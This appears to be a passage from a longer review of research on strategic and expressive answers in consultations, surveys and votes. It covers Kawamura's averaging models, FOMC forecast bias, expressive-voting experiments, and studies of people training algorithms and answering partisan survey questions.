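Most public consultations are not binding. The official or company running one reads the answers and then decides, and is free to treat an extreme answer as an exaggeration. In theory, knowing that their answers may be discounted gives people no reason to stop exaggerating.

In *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* (Kawamura, 2007), the economist Kohei Kawamura points out that a local authority often asks residents about a vague proposal and settles the details only once it knows how many agree. An authority that has not promised to follow a rule cannot use the median to keep people honest, because that works only if residents trust it to apply the median.

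### Why discounting does not restore honesty

Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, considers an official who must choose one level of a public service for everybody. The possible levels can be put on a scale from 0 to 100. Each resident knows only their own preferred level. The official and the other residents know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, whatever the others want. Each resident's loss rises with the square of the distance between the chosen level and their preferred one, and the official wants to minimize the total loss. The official's best choice is then the average of what they think each resident wants, even though no rule requires them to average.

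Suppose there are ten residents and the official believes whatever they write. A resident who wants 60 and expects the other nine to average 50 should answer 100, just as if the average were binding. The expected result is then 55.

The official can work this out too. If everyone who wants more than 50 answers 100, the official learns only that each of them has a peak between 50 and 100, and so should count the answer as 75. The resident who wants 60 now gets an expected result of 52.5, which is further from 60 than before. A more modest answer would move the result further still if the official counted it as less than 75.

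Moderate answers can still be credible, but only if few people want to give them. Suppose the form offers five options: cut spending a lot, cut it a little, leave it alone, raise it a little or raise it a lot. In equilibrium, someone whose peak is on the border between two neighbouring options must expect both to give results equally far from that peak. With ten residents, the border between "raise a little" and "raise a lot" is at 51.3. The official counts the milder answer as 50.7 and the stronger one as 75.7, so the expected results are about 50.1 and 52.6. Anyone who wants more than 51.3 therefore asks for a large rise.

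Kawamura's formula for five options gives these figures for groups of different sizes.

| Number of residents | Peaks of those who answer "raise a lot" | How the official should count that answer | Share choosing either end option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 to 100 | 90 | 40% |
| 2 | 58.5 to 100 | 79.3 | 83% |
| 10 | 51.3 to 100 | 75.7 | 97% |
| 100 | 50.1 to 100 | 75.1 | 99.7% |

A single resident can answer honestly, because the official wants what that resident wants. Adding a second resident doubles the share of answers at the ends. With a hundred residents, the three middle options are still credible, but almost nobody uses them.

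### The case for two options

If nearly everyone chooses an end option, the organisers lose little by offering only two options. Someone who can answer only "more" or "less" can't overstate how much more they want. In Kawamura's model, people who want more than 50 honestly choose "more" and the rest choose "less", whatever the size of the group.

How much accuracy the official loses by asking the simpler question depends on the number of residents. With two residents, the official's typical error (root mean square) in estimating their average peak is 10.2 points with two options and 7.7 with five. With ten residents, the errors are 4.6 and 4.4 points, so the three extra options add little accuracy.

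But if the ten residents answered the five-option question honestly, the error would be only 1.8 points. The case for two options therefore depends on people exaggerating about as much as the model predicts. Most people in the Karlsruhe donation vote could have voted more extremely than they did, so limiting them to "more for the workshop" or "more for the garden" would probably have lost a lot of honest information.

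Kawamura recommends two-option questions for consultations with many respondents. In *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, a summary for general readers, he also suggests that when a large survey uses a detailed scale, people reading the results may do best to count how many respondents are on each side and ignore how strongly they feel. His example of a two-option system is YouTube, which replaced its five-star ratings with "like" and "dislike".

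The organisers also have to put the dividing line in the right place. Suppose they ask ten residents whether the level should be above 80, and count a yes as 90 and a no as 40. Someone who wants 60 should say yes, because that gives an expected result of 54 instead of 49. Everyone who wants more than 51.5 should say yes, and most of them would answer falsely. A yes-or-no question removes the incentive to misreport only if it divides people at roughly the result they expect.

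Limiting advisers to two answers also helps little if they all want to push the official the same way. Kawamura gives the example of a scientist who advises on emissions policy and receives donations from a maker of low-emission cars. Suppose there are six such advisers, and each wants a result 42 points higher than their own evidence justifies. In equilibrium, an adviser gives the lower answer only if their evidence points to a level below 4.2. They give the higher answer about 96 per cent of the time, so the official learns almost nothing from it.

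### Large samples and shared facts

The model so far assumes that the official already knows how preferences are spread across the population. The average of ten thousand people is then almost certain to be close to 50, so there is no need to ask them. Kawamura therefore also considers an official who does not know where most people stand.

In this version, residents treat their own preference as evidence of what others want. Someone who wants 70 expects the others to average 60 rather than 50, which is still below 70, so this person still has a reason to exaggerate. If the official took the answers literally and 99 others answered honestly, anyone who wanted less than about 49 or more than about 51 would do best to choose the nearer end of the scale.

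In *Eliciting information from a large population*, Kawamura (2013) argues that no sample is large enough to reveal the true distribution of preferences. A larger sample reduces random error, but it also makes each answer less informative. Kawamura shows that an official who knows little in advance may do better to ask fewer people. This contradicts the usual advice on surveys, but it assumes that respondents know roughly how many others are answering and adjust their answers accordingly, which few members of the public probably do.

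A consultation may also ask what people know instead of what they want. Morgan and Stocken (2008) studied polls in which people differ in both information and ideology. They found that everyone may answer truthfully in a small poll but not in a large one. One answer in a large poll, like one vote in a large average, moves the result very little, so someone with a strong ideology can exaggerate in their preferred direction with little risk of overshooting the result they want.

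Kawamura notes that Morgan and Stocken's model already limits answers to two options. Such a limit therefore prevents people from overstating a preference, but not from lying about a fact. A resident who wants more police whatever the crime rate can still say they feel unsafe when they don't.

Morgan and Stocken's large polls can still be informative. In one equilibrium, centrists answer truthfully and extremists do not, and a policymaker who understands this can recover all the information respondents have. A policymaker who took the answers at face value would get a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) contains a related result for advisers who sometimes disagree with the person they advise. As the number of advisers grows, each message must convey almost no information, but the messages together may still convey a good deal.

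### Forecasts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, includes people who vote and people who can only advise. According to *The Forecasts of Individual FOMC Members* (Marquez and Kalfa, 2021), nineteen people take part and twelve vote: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven regional presidents, in rotation. Voters and nonvoters both submit economic forecasts. For years the committee published only summaries of them, but it now releases each participant's forecasts by name after ten years. A participant who skews a forecast therefore has little to fear from the public in the meantime.

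In *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, Tillmann (2011) compared the inflation forecasts of voters and non-voters. Non-voters who favoured higher interest rates predicted more inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured lower rates predicted less. Since high inflation is an argument for raising rates, Tillmann concluded that non-voters were using their forecasts to influence the decision.

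Rülke and Tillmann (2010) give an indication of the size of the effect in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, which covers forecasts from 1992 to 1998. They measured how often a forecast above the average of the other members' forecasts turned out too high, and how often one below it turned out too low. If forecasts are unbiased, both should happen half the time. The average of the two rates was 64 per cent for non-voters and 57 per cent for voters.

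The 90 per cent confidence intervals are 59 to 70 for non-voters and 49 to 65 for voters, so only the non-voters' figure differs clearly from 50 per cent. But the intervals overlap, and the 7-point gap between the two groups is not much larger than its standard error, roughly 6 points if the two estimates are independent. There was almost no gap for forecasts of growth or unemployment.

Honest mistakes could also produce figures above 50 per cent. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3 per cent, the other members' forecasts average 3, and two honest forecasters predict 2.7 and 3.3. Each forecast misses the outcome in the same direction as it departs from the consensus. Rülke and Tillmann's test assumes that forecasters have used all the available information, including what their colleagues think. If they haven't, non-voters could look strategic merely because their forecasts contain more random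 error.

Later studies disagree about whether non-voters exaggerate. Nakazono's *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members* (2013) found that governors stayed close to the previous consensus while regional presidents exaggerated. However, governors always vote and have a different job, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a vote. Comparing the same regional president in voting and non-voting years would be more convincing.

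Marquez and Kalfa analysed 865 forecasts from 1992 to 2007 and found that voters' inflation forecasts were on average 0.018 percentage points higher than non-voters', with a standard error of 0.021. They regard this as evidence against Tillmann. But an average difference near zero is compatible with Tillmann's finding, because non-voters who overstate inflation by 0.2 points would cancel out an equal number who understate it by 0.2.

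Local conditions may also influence regional presidents. *Regional, Individual and Political Determinants of FOMC Members' Key Macroeconomic Forecasts* reports that presidents from districts with high unemployment tended to predict lower inflation and higher national unemployment, and that the tendency was stronger among presidents without a vote. They may have been promoting their districts' interests, or they may honestly have given too much weight to local conditions.

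*Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017) offers another innocent explanation. Members who voted for a higher interest rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. They submitted their final forecasts after the vote, so they may have been predicting the effects of a rate they considered too low. However, members were supposed to base their forecasts on the policy they considered appropriate, which makes this explanation less convincing. Schultefrankenfeld also found that members who had just started or stopped dissenting were more hesitant to revise their forecasts, and he takes this as a sign that they were not exaggerating. But he compares dissenters with majority voters, so his study does not directly test whether people exaggerate more when they have no vote.

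The Fed evidence is therefore suggestive at best. The setting is also quite different from a public consultation, since the participants are experts who meet regularly and can argue their case in person.

### When people believe a survey matters

Having influence can tempt people to misreport their preferences, but it can also give them a reason to think before they answer. Economists who ask people how much they would pay for things like cleaner rivers call a survey consequential if respondents care about the outcome and believe their answers might affect it. Carson and Groves (2007) argued in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions* that standard economic reasoning applies only to consequential surveys. If an answer cannot affect anything, economic theory gives no reason to expect it to be truthful.

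The type of question determines whether a consequential survey also encourages strategic answers. Suppose a town asks whether every household should pay 40 euros a year for a new park, and is more likely to build it if more people say yes. A household that values the park at 60 euros a year should say yes, and one that values it at 25 should say no. Neither can gain by lying, provided that everyone would have to pay and nobody expects a cheaper plan if this one fails.

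Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested this reasoning in a field experiment that varied the chance that a yes-or-no vote would be binding. People voted much the same way whether the vote was certain to be binding or only might be, but they voted differently when it had no chance of being binding. This suggests that people can vote as truthfully in an advisory vote as in a binding one if they believe that somebody may act on the result.

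If the town instead asks each household what the park is worth and compares the average with the cost, the household that values it at 60 euros has a reason to write 500. But if households suspect the town will charge them whatever they write, they have a reason to understate the value. Households are more tempted to misreport in either direction when they believe the survey matters.

Believing that their answers will have influence should therefore improve people's answers most when they need some effort to work out what they want and cannot gain by lying, as with a single yes-or-no proposal at a fixed price. This belief is more likely to distort answers when people already know what they want, can guess which side of the average they are on, and have a long scale to answer on. A consultation on an unfamiliar subject with a scale from 0 to 100 could lead people to think harder about their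 views and then overstate them.

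## When one answer hardly changes the result

People who think their answer will barely affect the result have little reason to exaggerate in order to sway it, but they also risk little by writing whatever feels good. Economists have studied the second effect mostly in elections, where they call it expressive voting. Their experiments have had mixed results on whether people follow their consciences more freely as their influence shrinks. In a related experiment on training an algorithm, people became more selfish when they had less influence.

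### The price of a satisfying vote

In *The Charity of the Uncharitable* (1971), the economist Gordon Tullock compared two ways of giving 100 dollars to charity. A person who donates the money is 100 dollars poorer. A person who votes for a tax that takes 100 dollars from everyone and gives it to charity loses money because of their vote only if that vote decides the outcome. A majority may therefore vote for the tax even though none of them would have donated alone. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) treats this comparison as the starting point for most later tests.

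Let *e* be the satisfaction of voting for the tax, expressed in money, *M* the material stake, and *π* the chance that one vote decides the result. Someone who would otherwise prefer to keep the money votes for the tax when

*e* > *πM*.

Suppose a person gets satisfaction worth 50 cents from voting for a tax that would cost them 100 dollars. With a 1 in 10 chance of casting the deciding vote, supporting the tax has an expected cost of 10 dollars, so they vote against it. At 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 10 cents, so they vote in favour. They switch at 1 in 200, where the expected cost equals the 50 cents of satisfaction.

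The philosopher Loren Lomasky and the economist Geoffrey Brennan developed this reasoning into a general theory in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). The satisfaction of voting for something is the same however many other people vote, but the chance that one vote decides the result falls as the electorate grows, so expressive motives should dominate in large elections. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average chance of one vote deciding the 2008 US presidential election was 1 in 60 million. At those odds, a voter who gets 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from voting one way would need more than 30 million dollars at stake in the result to vote the other way. Brennan and James Buchanan had earlier compared such voters to sports fans, who cheer to show their loyalty and don't expect to change the score.

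An average works slightly differently, because every answer is certain to move it a little. Suppose a town asks residents how much each household should pay for the library, on a scale from 0 to 80 euros a year, and will charge everyone the average. One resident never uses the library and would rather pay nothing, but would feel a pride worth 1 euro to them if they wrote 40. Writing 40 instead of 0 raises the average, and the resident's own bill, by 4 euros if ten people answer and by 40 cents if a hundred do. So the resident writes 0 in a group of ten and 40 in a group of a hundred.

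### Which answers feel good

This resident's expressive answer is in the middle of the scale, and the selfish one is at one end. The theory predicts only that people will give satisfying answers more often when doing so harms their own interests less. It doesn't imply that those answers are extreme.

The answer people find satisfying to give depends on the person and the question. Some like to be generous. Partisans may enjoy giving answers that flatter their side. Tyran and Wagner mention British voters who backed leaving the European Union in 2016 out of patriotism or protest, but said afterwards they would have voted to remain if they had thought leaving could win. Someone who takes pride in being reasonable may write 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 while wanting 8.

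A dislike of lying is also more likely to prevail in a large group, where exaggerating gains little. But the same person may also have less reason there to resist an answer that feels good. They will be honest if honesty feels best, but they lose little by writing 10 if they would enjoy it. An organiser who knows only that each answer counts for little therefore cannot predict whether the answers will be extreme.

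### Experiments that change the odds

People vote even when they cannot affect the result. Morton and colleagues studied French presidential elections in overseas territories, where many people voted after exit polls from the mainland were public. The early polling news reduced turnout there by about 11 per cent, but many still voted. Their ballots were strictly expressive, although nobody can tell whether they would have chosen differently if the race had still been open.

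Researchers test this by giving people a financial reason to vote against the fairer option and varying the odds that their vote will count. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) had 104 participants choose between two options in groups of 4 to 24. Some members had no vote and earned more under option A, which was also fairer and produced more money overall. The members with a vote earned more under option B. They could vote for either option at a small cost, or abstain for free. The computer picked one voter at random and applied that person's choice to the group, so each voter knew their exact chance of deciding, which ranged from 9 to 100 per cent.

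As a vote became less likely to decide the outcome, a larger share of voters chose the fair option, as the theory predicts. But fewer than half of the voters chose it. Votes for the selfish option also fell more steeply than votes for the fair option rose, so more people abstained. Some of the apparent shift towards fairness therefore came from selfish people abstaining.

Careless votes can also be mistaken for moral ones. When a vote hardly counts, a mistake has almost no consequences, and someone who picks at random will sometimes pick the fair option. Shayo and Harel (2012) allowed for this by adding an option that left the person deciding no better off and gave others less. Their 360 participants divided 50 dollars in groups of six, in which four people had money at stake and two were observers.

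Among the people with money at stake, 29 per cent supported an equal division when their chance of deciding the outcome was 24 per cent, and 40 per cent did when it was 1 in 10,000. The difference is only weakly significant. The observers chose equality between 75 and 100 per cent of the time, whatever the odds.

The theory does not easily explain that contrast. At odds of 1 in 10,000, a vote for equality had an expected cost of at most half a cent, so the people with money at stake had almost as little to lose as the observers. Yet most of them did not vote for an equal division. They may have disliked voting against their own interests even when it cost them almost nothing, or they may not have multiplied the stake by the odds.

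Kamenica and Egan Brad (2014) found that people's chance of affecting the result made no clear difference to how they voted. The 459 participants were in groups of nine, and each participant had 5, 10 or 15 dollars. They chose between sharing all the money equally and keeping what they had, and the group decided either by majority or through one randomly picked member. Participants favoured sharing in 49 per cent of their choices. Their political ideology was related to their votes, but no more strongly when a vote was unlikely to count, as it should have been if they were using such votes to express their ideology.

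### Votes on charity

Tyran (2004) ran classroom experiments with 220 participants that stayed closer to Tullock's example. Everyone received about 10 dollars and voted on a proposal to donate the money. In the basic version, everyone's money went to charity if enough people approved. In another version, only those who had approved had to donate, so a yes vote was expensive if the proposal passed. Tyran also varied the approval needed to pass, from 1 to 99 per cent, and asked participants how many others they expected to approve.

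In the basic version, people who expect a clear result in either direction can approve at little risk to their money, so approval should be lowest among those who expect a close vote. Instead, approval tended to rise with the number of others participants expected to approve.

Tyran interprets this as bandwagon voting, in which people enjoy being on the winning side. That motive is still expressive, but it depends on what others do rather than on a low cost. Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so someone who has already decided to donate may expect more donors.

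Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2022), in *Counting on my vote not counting*, reached a more favourable conclusion, also studying votes about charity. In their model, members who support an ethical proposal get some satisfaction from doing so, and everyone pays if it passes. Under certain conditions, larger committees and stricter voting rules should both increase the share of votes in favour, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome. Their laboratory results agreed with these predictions.

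The chance that one vote decides the result depends on the voting rule. In a committee of five, one member faces four others who are each equally likely to vote yes or no. Under majority rule, that member's vote decides the result when the others split two against two, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. If the proposal needs unanimous support, that vote decides the result only when all four others vote yes, which happens 6.25 per cent of the time. Someone who wants credit for supporting the proposal but doesn't want to pay for it can therefore vote yes more safely under unanimity.

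But a member who thinks one step further may realise that the others are making the same calculation. If all four of the others vote yes because they expect the proposal to fail, the remaining member's vote decides the result. Ginzburg and colleagues therefore let the people in their model differ in how many steps ahead they think.

The two studies are difficult to reconcile fully. Part of Tyran's test relies on people's beliefs about other voters, but those beliefs may result from their own intentions. Changing the size of the group can also make the results hard to interpret. Tyran and Wagner point out that a larger group usually gives more to charity in total and imposes the decision on more people. A rise in yes votes could then reflect the size of the donation as well as the low cost of supporting it. Making the rules stricter in a committee of the same size avoids both problems.

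In their 2016 survey, Tyran and Wagner counted two studies that clearly supported the theory, three that gave weak support and four that gave none. Feddersen and colleagues' study was one of the two. The other was Bischoff and Egbert (2013), in which 418 participants voted in eight referendums on donations. People were more likely to vote for a donation if they thought their vote was unlikely to decide the result, but also if they considered the charity important or knew that it had been popular in earlier votes. Bischoff and Egbert did not estimate which motive mattered most.

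People also have to notice that they have little influence before it can change their answers. In the Karlsruhe donation vote, most voters under the mean rule overestimated their influence. In an experiment by Dittmann and colleagues, the amounts people would pay for the right to vote were consistent with caring about the result but misjudging their chance of affecting it. People may therefore feel that their answer matters a good deal even when it counts for a thousandth of the total.

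### Training an algorithm alone or in a crowd

Low influence can also weaken the sense of responsibility that makes a generous answer satisfying. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) tested this in *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* by using people's decisions to train an algorithm. Their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), gives the design and results in detail.

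The researchers ran the experiment online in 2020 with students from the Frankfurt laboratory's participant pool. Everyone first completed five dull tasks, searching for strings of digits in a grid of zeros and ones, to earn the points they would later divide. The computer then paired them, and one member of each pair, whom economists call the dictator, made 30 choices between two divisions of points. In many, one option gave the dictator more and the other gave the partner more. The computer picked one choice at random and paid both people accordingly.

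The researchers used the choices to train a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It predicted which option the dictator would choose in a 31st case, and both people received the payoffs from that option. This payment made up half of their total, so the dictators had good reason to care what the algorithm learned. All 127 dictators in the analysis knew in advance that their choices would train it.

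What differed was whose choices went into the training and whose payoffs the algorithm decided.

| Choices that trained the algorithm | Pairs whose payoffs it decided | Dictators | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | The dictator's own pair | 34 | 66.0% |
| The dictator's and those of 99 earlier participants | The dictator's own pair | 29 | 80.3% |
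| The dictator's and those of one earlier dictator | Both dictators' pairs | 34 | 80.1% |
| The dictator's alone | A different pair | 30 | 68.5% |

Pooling each person's data with 99 other people's raised the share of selfish choices by 14 percentage points. The groups compared were small, so the estimate is rough. Its standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of about 3 to 26 points.

Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight a typical dictator gave to the partner's money. In their model, the satisfaction of a dictator who already has more than the partner is (1 − *β*) times the dictator's payoff plus *β* times the partner's. The estimated *β* was 0.39 for dictators who trained the algorithm alone and 0.25 for those whose choices were one source among a hundred. This means a dictator who trained the algorithm alone would give up a euro if the partner gained at least 1.54 euros,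 while one among a hundred would require a gain of at least 2.95 euros.

### Diffused responsibility

The researchers attribute the change to diffused responsibility. Someone who contributes one per cent of the training data can think that the algorithm will turn out much the same whatever they do, and use this as an excuse for taking more. The idea goes back to Darley and Latané's 1968 work on the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

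Pooling also weakened the dictators' financial incentives, since their choices now had little effect on their own final payment. The fourth treatment separates incentives from responsibility by using dictators who had no financial stake in how they trained the algorithm but were fully responsible for what it did to another pair. They behaved much like the dictators who trained it for their own pair, so Klockmann and colleagues conclude that responsibility mattered and incentives did not.

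The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Those two treatments differed by 2.5 points, with a range from about 10 points less selfish to 15 points more selfish. That range does not rule out an effect of incentives as large as the effect of pooling.

Sharing the training with one other dictator had the same effect as sharing it with 99. If dictators had felt responsible in proportion to their influence, sharing with one other would have reduced that feeling much less. Dictators who shared with one other supplied half of the training data for their own pair and half for another pair, which received half the usual payment from the prediction. Their total influence on payoffs therefore fell by only about a quarter. They seem to have needed only one other person to share the blame with.

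The dictators' beliefs fit this account fairly well. Among those who trained the algorithm for strangers, selfish choices rose by 13.5 percentage points for each additional selfish prediction, out of three, that they expected from the algorithm in their own pair. Among those who contributed one per cent of the data, the figure was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people without influence did not need other people's selfishness as an excuse, because their lack of influence already gave them one. However, the difference between the two estimates is uncertain, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

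### Why less influence can make people more or less generous

Tullock's voters become more generous as their influence falls, whereas the Frankfurt dictators became less generous. One difference is that a generous vote costs almost nothing when the voter has little influence. In Frankfurt, generosity still cost the dictator money after pooling because the computer paid out one of the 30 choices directly.

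Pooling made generosity cheaper. Suppose a generous choice costs the dictator 1 euro directly and another euro through the algorithm. Once the dictator supplies only one per cent of the training data, the total cost falls from 2 euros to about 1.01. If generous choices were as satisfying as before, dictators should have made more of them. They made fewer, so on this reasoning the satisfaction must have fallen by more than half. Such a large fall is surprising, because the direct loss to the partner had not changed. Some dictators apparently used their small part in the training to excuse their choices, even though they alone were responsible for the direct consequences.

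Both effects may occur in ordinary votes, where a voter with little influence pays less for a generous choice but may also feel less responsible for the result. The effects could cancel out, which might be one reason so many of the voting experiments found no effect. Tyran and Wagner raise a related doubt about experiments in which the computer picks one voter to decide for everyone. That voter bears full responsibility for the result, whereas after a majority vote perhaps nobody feels responsible.

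If so, the form of a public-input process should matter. Residents who say how much the town should spend on a homeless shelter gain nothing directly from a stingy answer, so their position is close to that of Tullock's voters. People whose everyday choices become training data, such as shoppers whose purchases train a recommendation system, get what they choose at once, as the Frankfurt dictators did. Choosing generously still means giving something up, even if their choices are a small share of the training data.

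Neither effect is exaggeration in the sense of claiming a more extreme position than the one a person most prefers. A selfish choice in Frankfurt paid the dictator directly and may have been sincere. The effects are still a problem for developers, because the same people revealed noticeably different preferences when they believed they were one source among many, and large training sets nearly always put people in that position.

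### Knowing that one is training an AI

Every dictator in the Frankfurt experiment knew about the algorithm, so the experiment isolates the effect of having less influence over it. It doesn't measure the effect of knowing about the training, which may be in the opposite direction.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants who knew their responses would train an AI to make offers rejected more unfair offers than those who did not, even when they would not face that AI themselves. They continued to reject more unfair offers when they played again later and knew their answers would no longer train anything.

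This behaviour resembles strategic exaggeration. The participants gave up money they would otherwise have accepted in order to teach the AI to be fairer, so their responses made them seem less tolerant of unfairness than they normally are. A developer who took the responses as ordinary behaviour would misjudge people's preferences, although the resulting AI might well make the offers people want.

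A companion experiment to the Frankfurt study found a narrower effect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), dictators' choices trained an algorithm that would also make decisions for later participants. Knowing this did not by itself make the dictators more generous. Giving them a share of later dictators' earnings did not either, since they could then profit only from an algorithm that favoured dictators. They chose equal divisions more often only when the algorithm's later choices might harm them personally.

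So people in the ultimatum game trained the AI to be fair to benefit others, while the dictators did so only to protect themselves. The roles may explain part of the difference. People who receive an unfair offer may enjoy punishing whoever made it, and training an AI gives them another reason to do so, whereas a dictator has to give up an advantage that nobody is challenging.

An experiment that separated the two influences would need four groups. Two would know that their choices train an AI, one with each person as the only trainer and the other with many trainers. The other two would make the same choices in the same group sizes, with no mention of training. If people try to teach the AI only when they feel they can affect it, the extra rejections in the ultimatum game should shrink as the number of trainers grows. If they reject unfair offers mainly because setting an example feels right,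 the number of trainers should make little difference.

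## Extreme answers in surveys and online ratings

Most people who fill in a survey don't know how their answers will be combined, yet they give many extreme ones. For *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues asked Americans in February 2016 about ten policy proposals, such as a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. One group of 1,095 people answered on an ordinary seven-point scale, from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". About 42 per cent of their answers were at one of the two ends.

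That is close to the 44 per cent of choices at the predicted endpoint in the Milan experiment, but the figures are not comparable. With seven options instead of Milan's 21, people answering at random would choose one of the two ends 29 per cent of the time, and nobody knows what these respondents really thought.

### Scales on which strong words are free

The agree-disagree scale, which Rensis Likert developed in the early 1930s, is still the most common tool in survey research. Respondents can "strongly agree" with as many statements as they like. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) point out in *Who cares?* that respondents lose nothing on such a scale by overstating an opinion or reporting one they don't have.

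But an answer at the end of a short scale is not necessarily an exaggeration. Suppose two people strongly favour stricter gun laws, but one would campaign for them every weekend and the other would barely notice if they failed. Both can honestly tick the last box because the form has no stronger option.

Some people also choose the ends of the scale out of habit, whatever the question, which survey researchers call extreme response style. Quarfoot and colleagues' data are consistent with such a habit. In a second group of about a thousand people, 13 per cent chose an end for at least eight of the ten proposals, and 3 per cent did so for all ten. If every answer had an independent 42 per cent chance of being at an end, fewer than 2 per cent would do so for eight or more. But some of these respondents may have cared about politics more than most, so the pattern does not prove that they were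 answering by habit.

This kind of habit has nothing to do with averaging, and announcing the median rule would not change it. But it still gives people who like strong words extra influence over an average, even if they don't seek it.

### Paying for accurate answers

Insincere answers are easiest to detect when a question has a correct answer. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party have long described the economy more favourably than its opponents do. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether respondents believe their own descriptions by paying some respondents for correct answers.

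Their two surveys, in 2004 and 2008, used nationally representative samples and asked for figures such as the unemployment rate. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in favor of the respondent's party minus the percentage that were wrong against it. The bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 points when respondents earned one or two dollars for each correct answer. The standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, so the true effect of payment could be anything from negligible to nearly the whole bias.

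In 2008 the researchers also showed a third group a message asking them to answer as accurately as they could. The message reduced the bias about as much as payment did. The bias was 3.4 points with the message, 3.8 with payment and 9.9 with neither.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found a similar effect of payment. In the first experiment, the gap between the parties' average answers fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent of the length of the scale. In the second, it fell from 14.5 to 5.8 per cent, and to 2.8 per cent when respondents could also be paid for admitting they didn't know.

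Partisans may knowingly give a false answer to cheer for their side, much as expressive voters do. Or they may not know the unemployment rate and reason that it must be high because the other party is in power. If payment makes them think harder, their unpaid answer may have been lazy rather than dishonest. Prior and colleagues also mention that some people may give answers they know to be wrong in order to influence public opinion. That would be close to strategic exaggeration, but payment discourages all of these behaviors, so these experiments cannot show how common it is.

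*The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions* (Graham and Huber, 2022) provides some evidence that people answer expressively more for their own satisfaction than to be heard. The study let respondents choose whether to answer extra questions.

An experiment by Robbett and Matthews (2018) supports the same conclusion. They paid all participants for correct answers to political questions. Some decided alone, and others voted in a group that earned the money only if a majority was right. The gap between the parties was about 5 percentage points among people who decided alone and about 13 among those who voted. Participants trying to influence the outcome for political effect would have had more power when deciding alone. The result therefore fits expressive answering better than an attempt to influence the outcome, since a flattering error costs less when other people's votes may outweigh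 it.

### How much of the gap was insincere

Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that this research has shown much less insincerity than many readers assume. The early experiments mostly asked about things the parties hardly disagreed on, such as the exact size of a budget item. Paying people who said "don't know" may also have discouraged honest guesses, which would narrow the gap between the parties without reducing lying. And respondents who distrust official figures may, when paid, give the answer they think the researchers want.

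Malka and Adelman also cite later work by Peterson and Iyengar on subjects that divide the parties sharply, including climate change and voter fraud. Most of the partisan gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by only about a third on average. They treat this as a weaker effect than in the early studies. The effect is proportionally smaller, but a third of a 30-point gap is 10 points, almost as large as the entire gap Prior and colleagues started with.

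Some respondents are insincere. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which photograph showed more people. The answer was obvious, but 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 per cent of non-voters.

Belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election appears to be much more sincere. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) tested several ways of getting Republicans to admit that they did not believe it. Two asked respondents to be honest. Another was a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Half of the lists include the statement about fraud, and the difference in the average count shows what share of people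 believe it. Two other methods let people express related feelings separately. None of these methods reduced Republicans' stated belief by a statistically significant amount.

Asking people to be honest is a weak treatment, so its failure proves little by itself. Graham and Yair's bets are more persuasive. In November 2020 and July 2021, they let people bet on whether Trump would be president on a given date, as his allies were predicting. Nobody could dispute who had won such a bet, and respondents had no reason to guess what the researchers believed. The results suggest that about 80 per cent of the Republicans who predicted in 2020 that Trump would overturn the election were sincere, as were more than 90 per cent of those who predicted in 2021 that he would be reinstated.

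Some people who answered sincerely were still uncertain. About half of those who said fraud had decided the election were confident of it, and the rest thought it probable. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), reaches the same conclusions. In a short note, *Trump's Big Lie*, Graham says that polls exaggerate belief in misinformation on most issues, but that belief in election fraud is an exception.

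Newer evidence is mixed. Graham used bets again after Trump's 2024 victory, this time on economic forecasts, and found no sign that respondents had been exaggerating, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. But across 44 American studies, treatments designed to reduce expressive answers narrowed the average gap between the parties from about 19 to 14 per cent of the scale. Proportionally, the gap shrank no more among strong partisans than among weak ones, which is odd if party loyalty is the cause. Expressive answering therefore seems to be real but modest, and it varies a good deal by topic.

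### From facts to values

Researchers cannot pay people for correctly answering how high the minimum wage should be, because the question has no correct answer. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people might misstate their attitudes for the same reasons they misstate facts. Malka and Adelman reply that nobody has produced convincing evidence that people do this on politically important issues.

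Evidence is lacking partly because suitable tests are lacking. Insincerity is also harder to define for values than for factual answers. Someone who knows that unemployment is 5 per cent but answers 9 has given a false answer. But people who say they strongly support a tax policy, mainly because it is their party's, may be sincere even though their answer expresses an identity.

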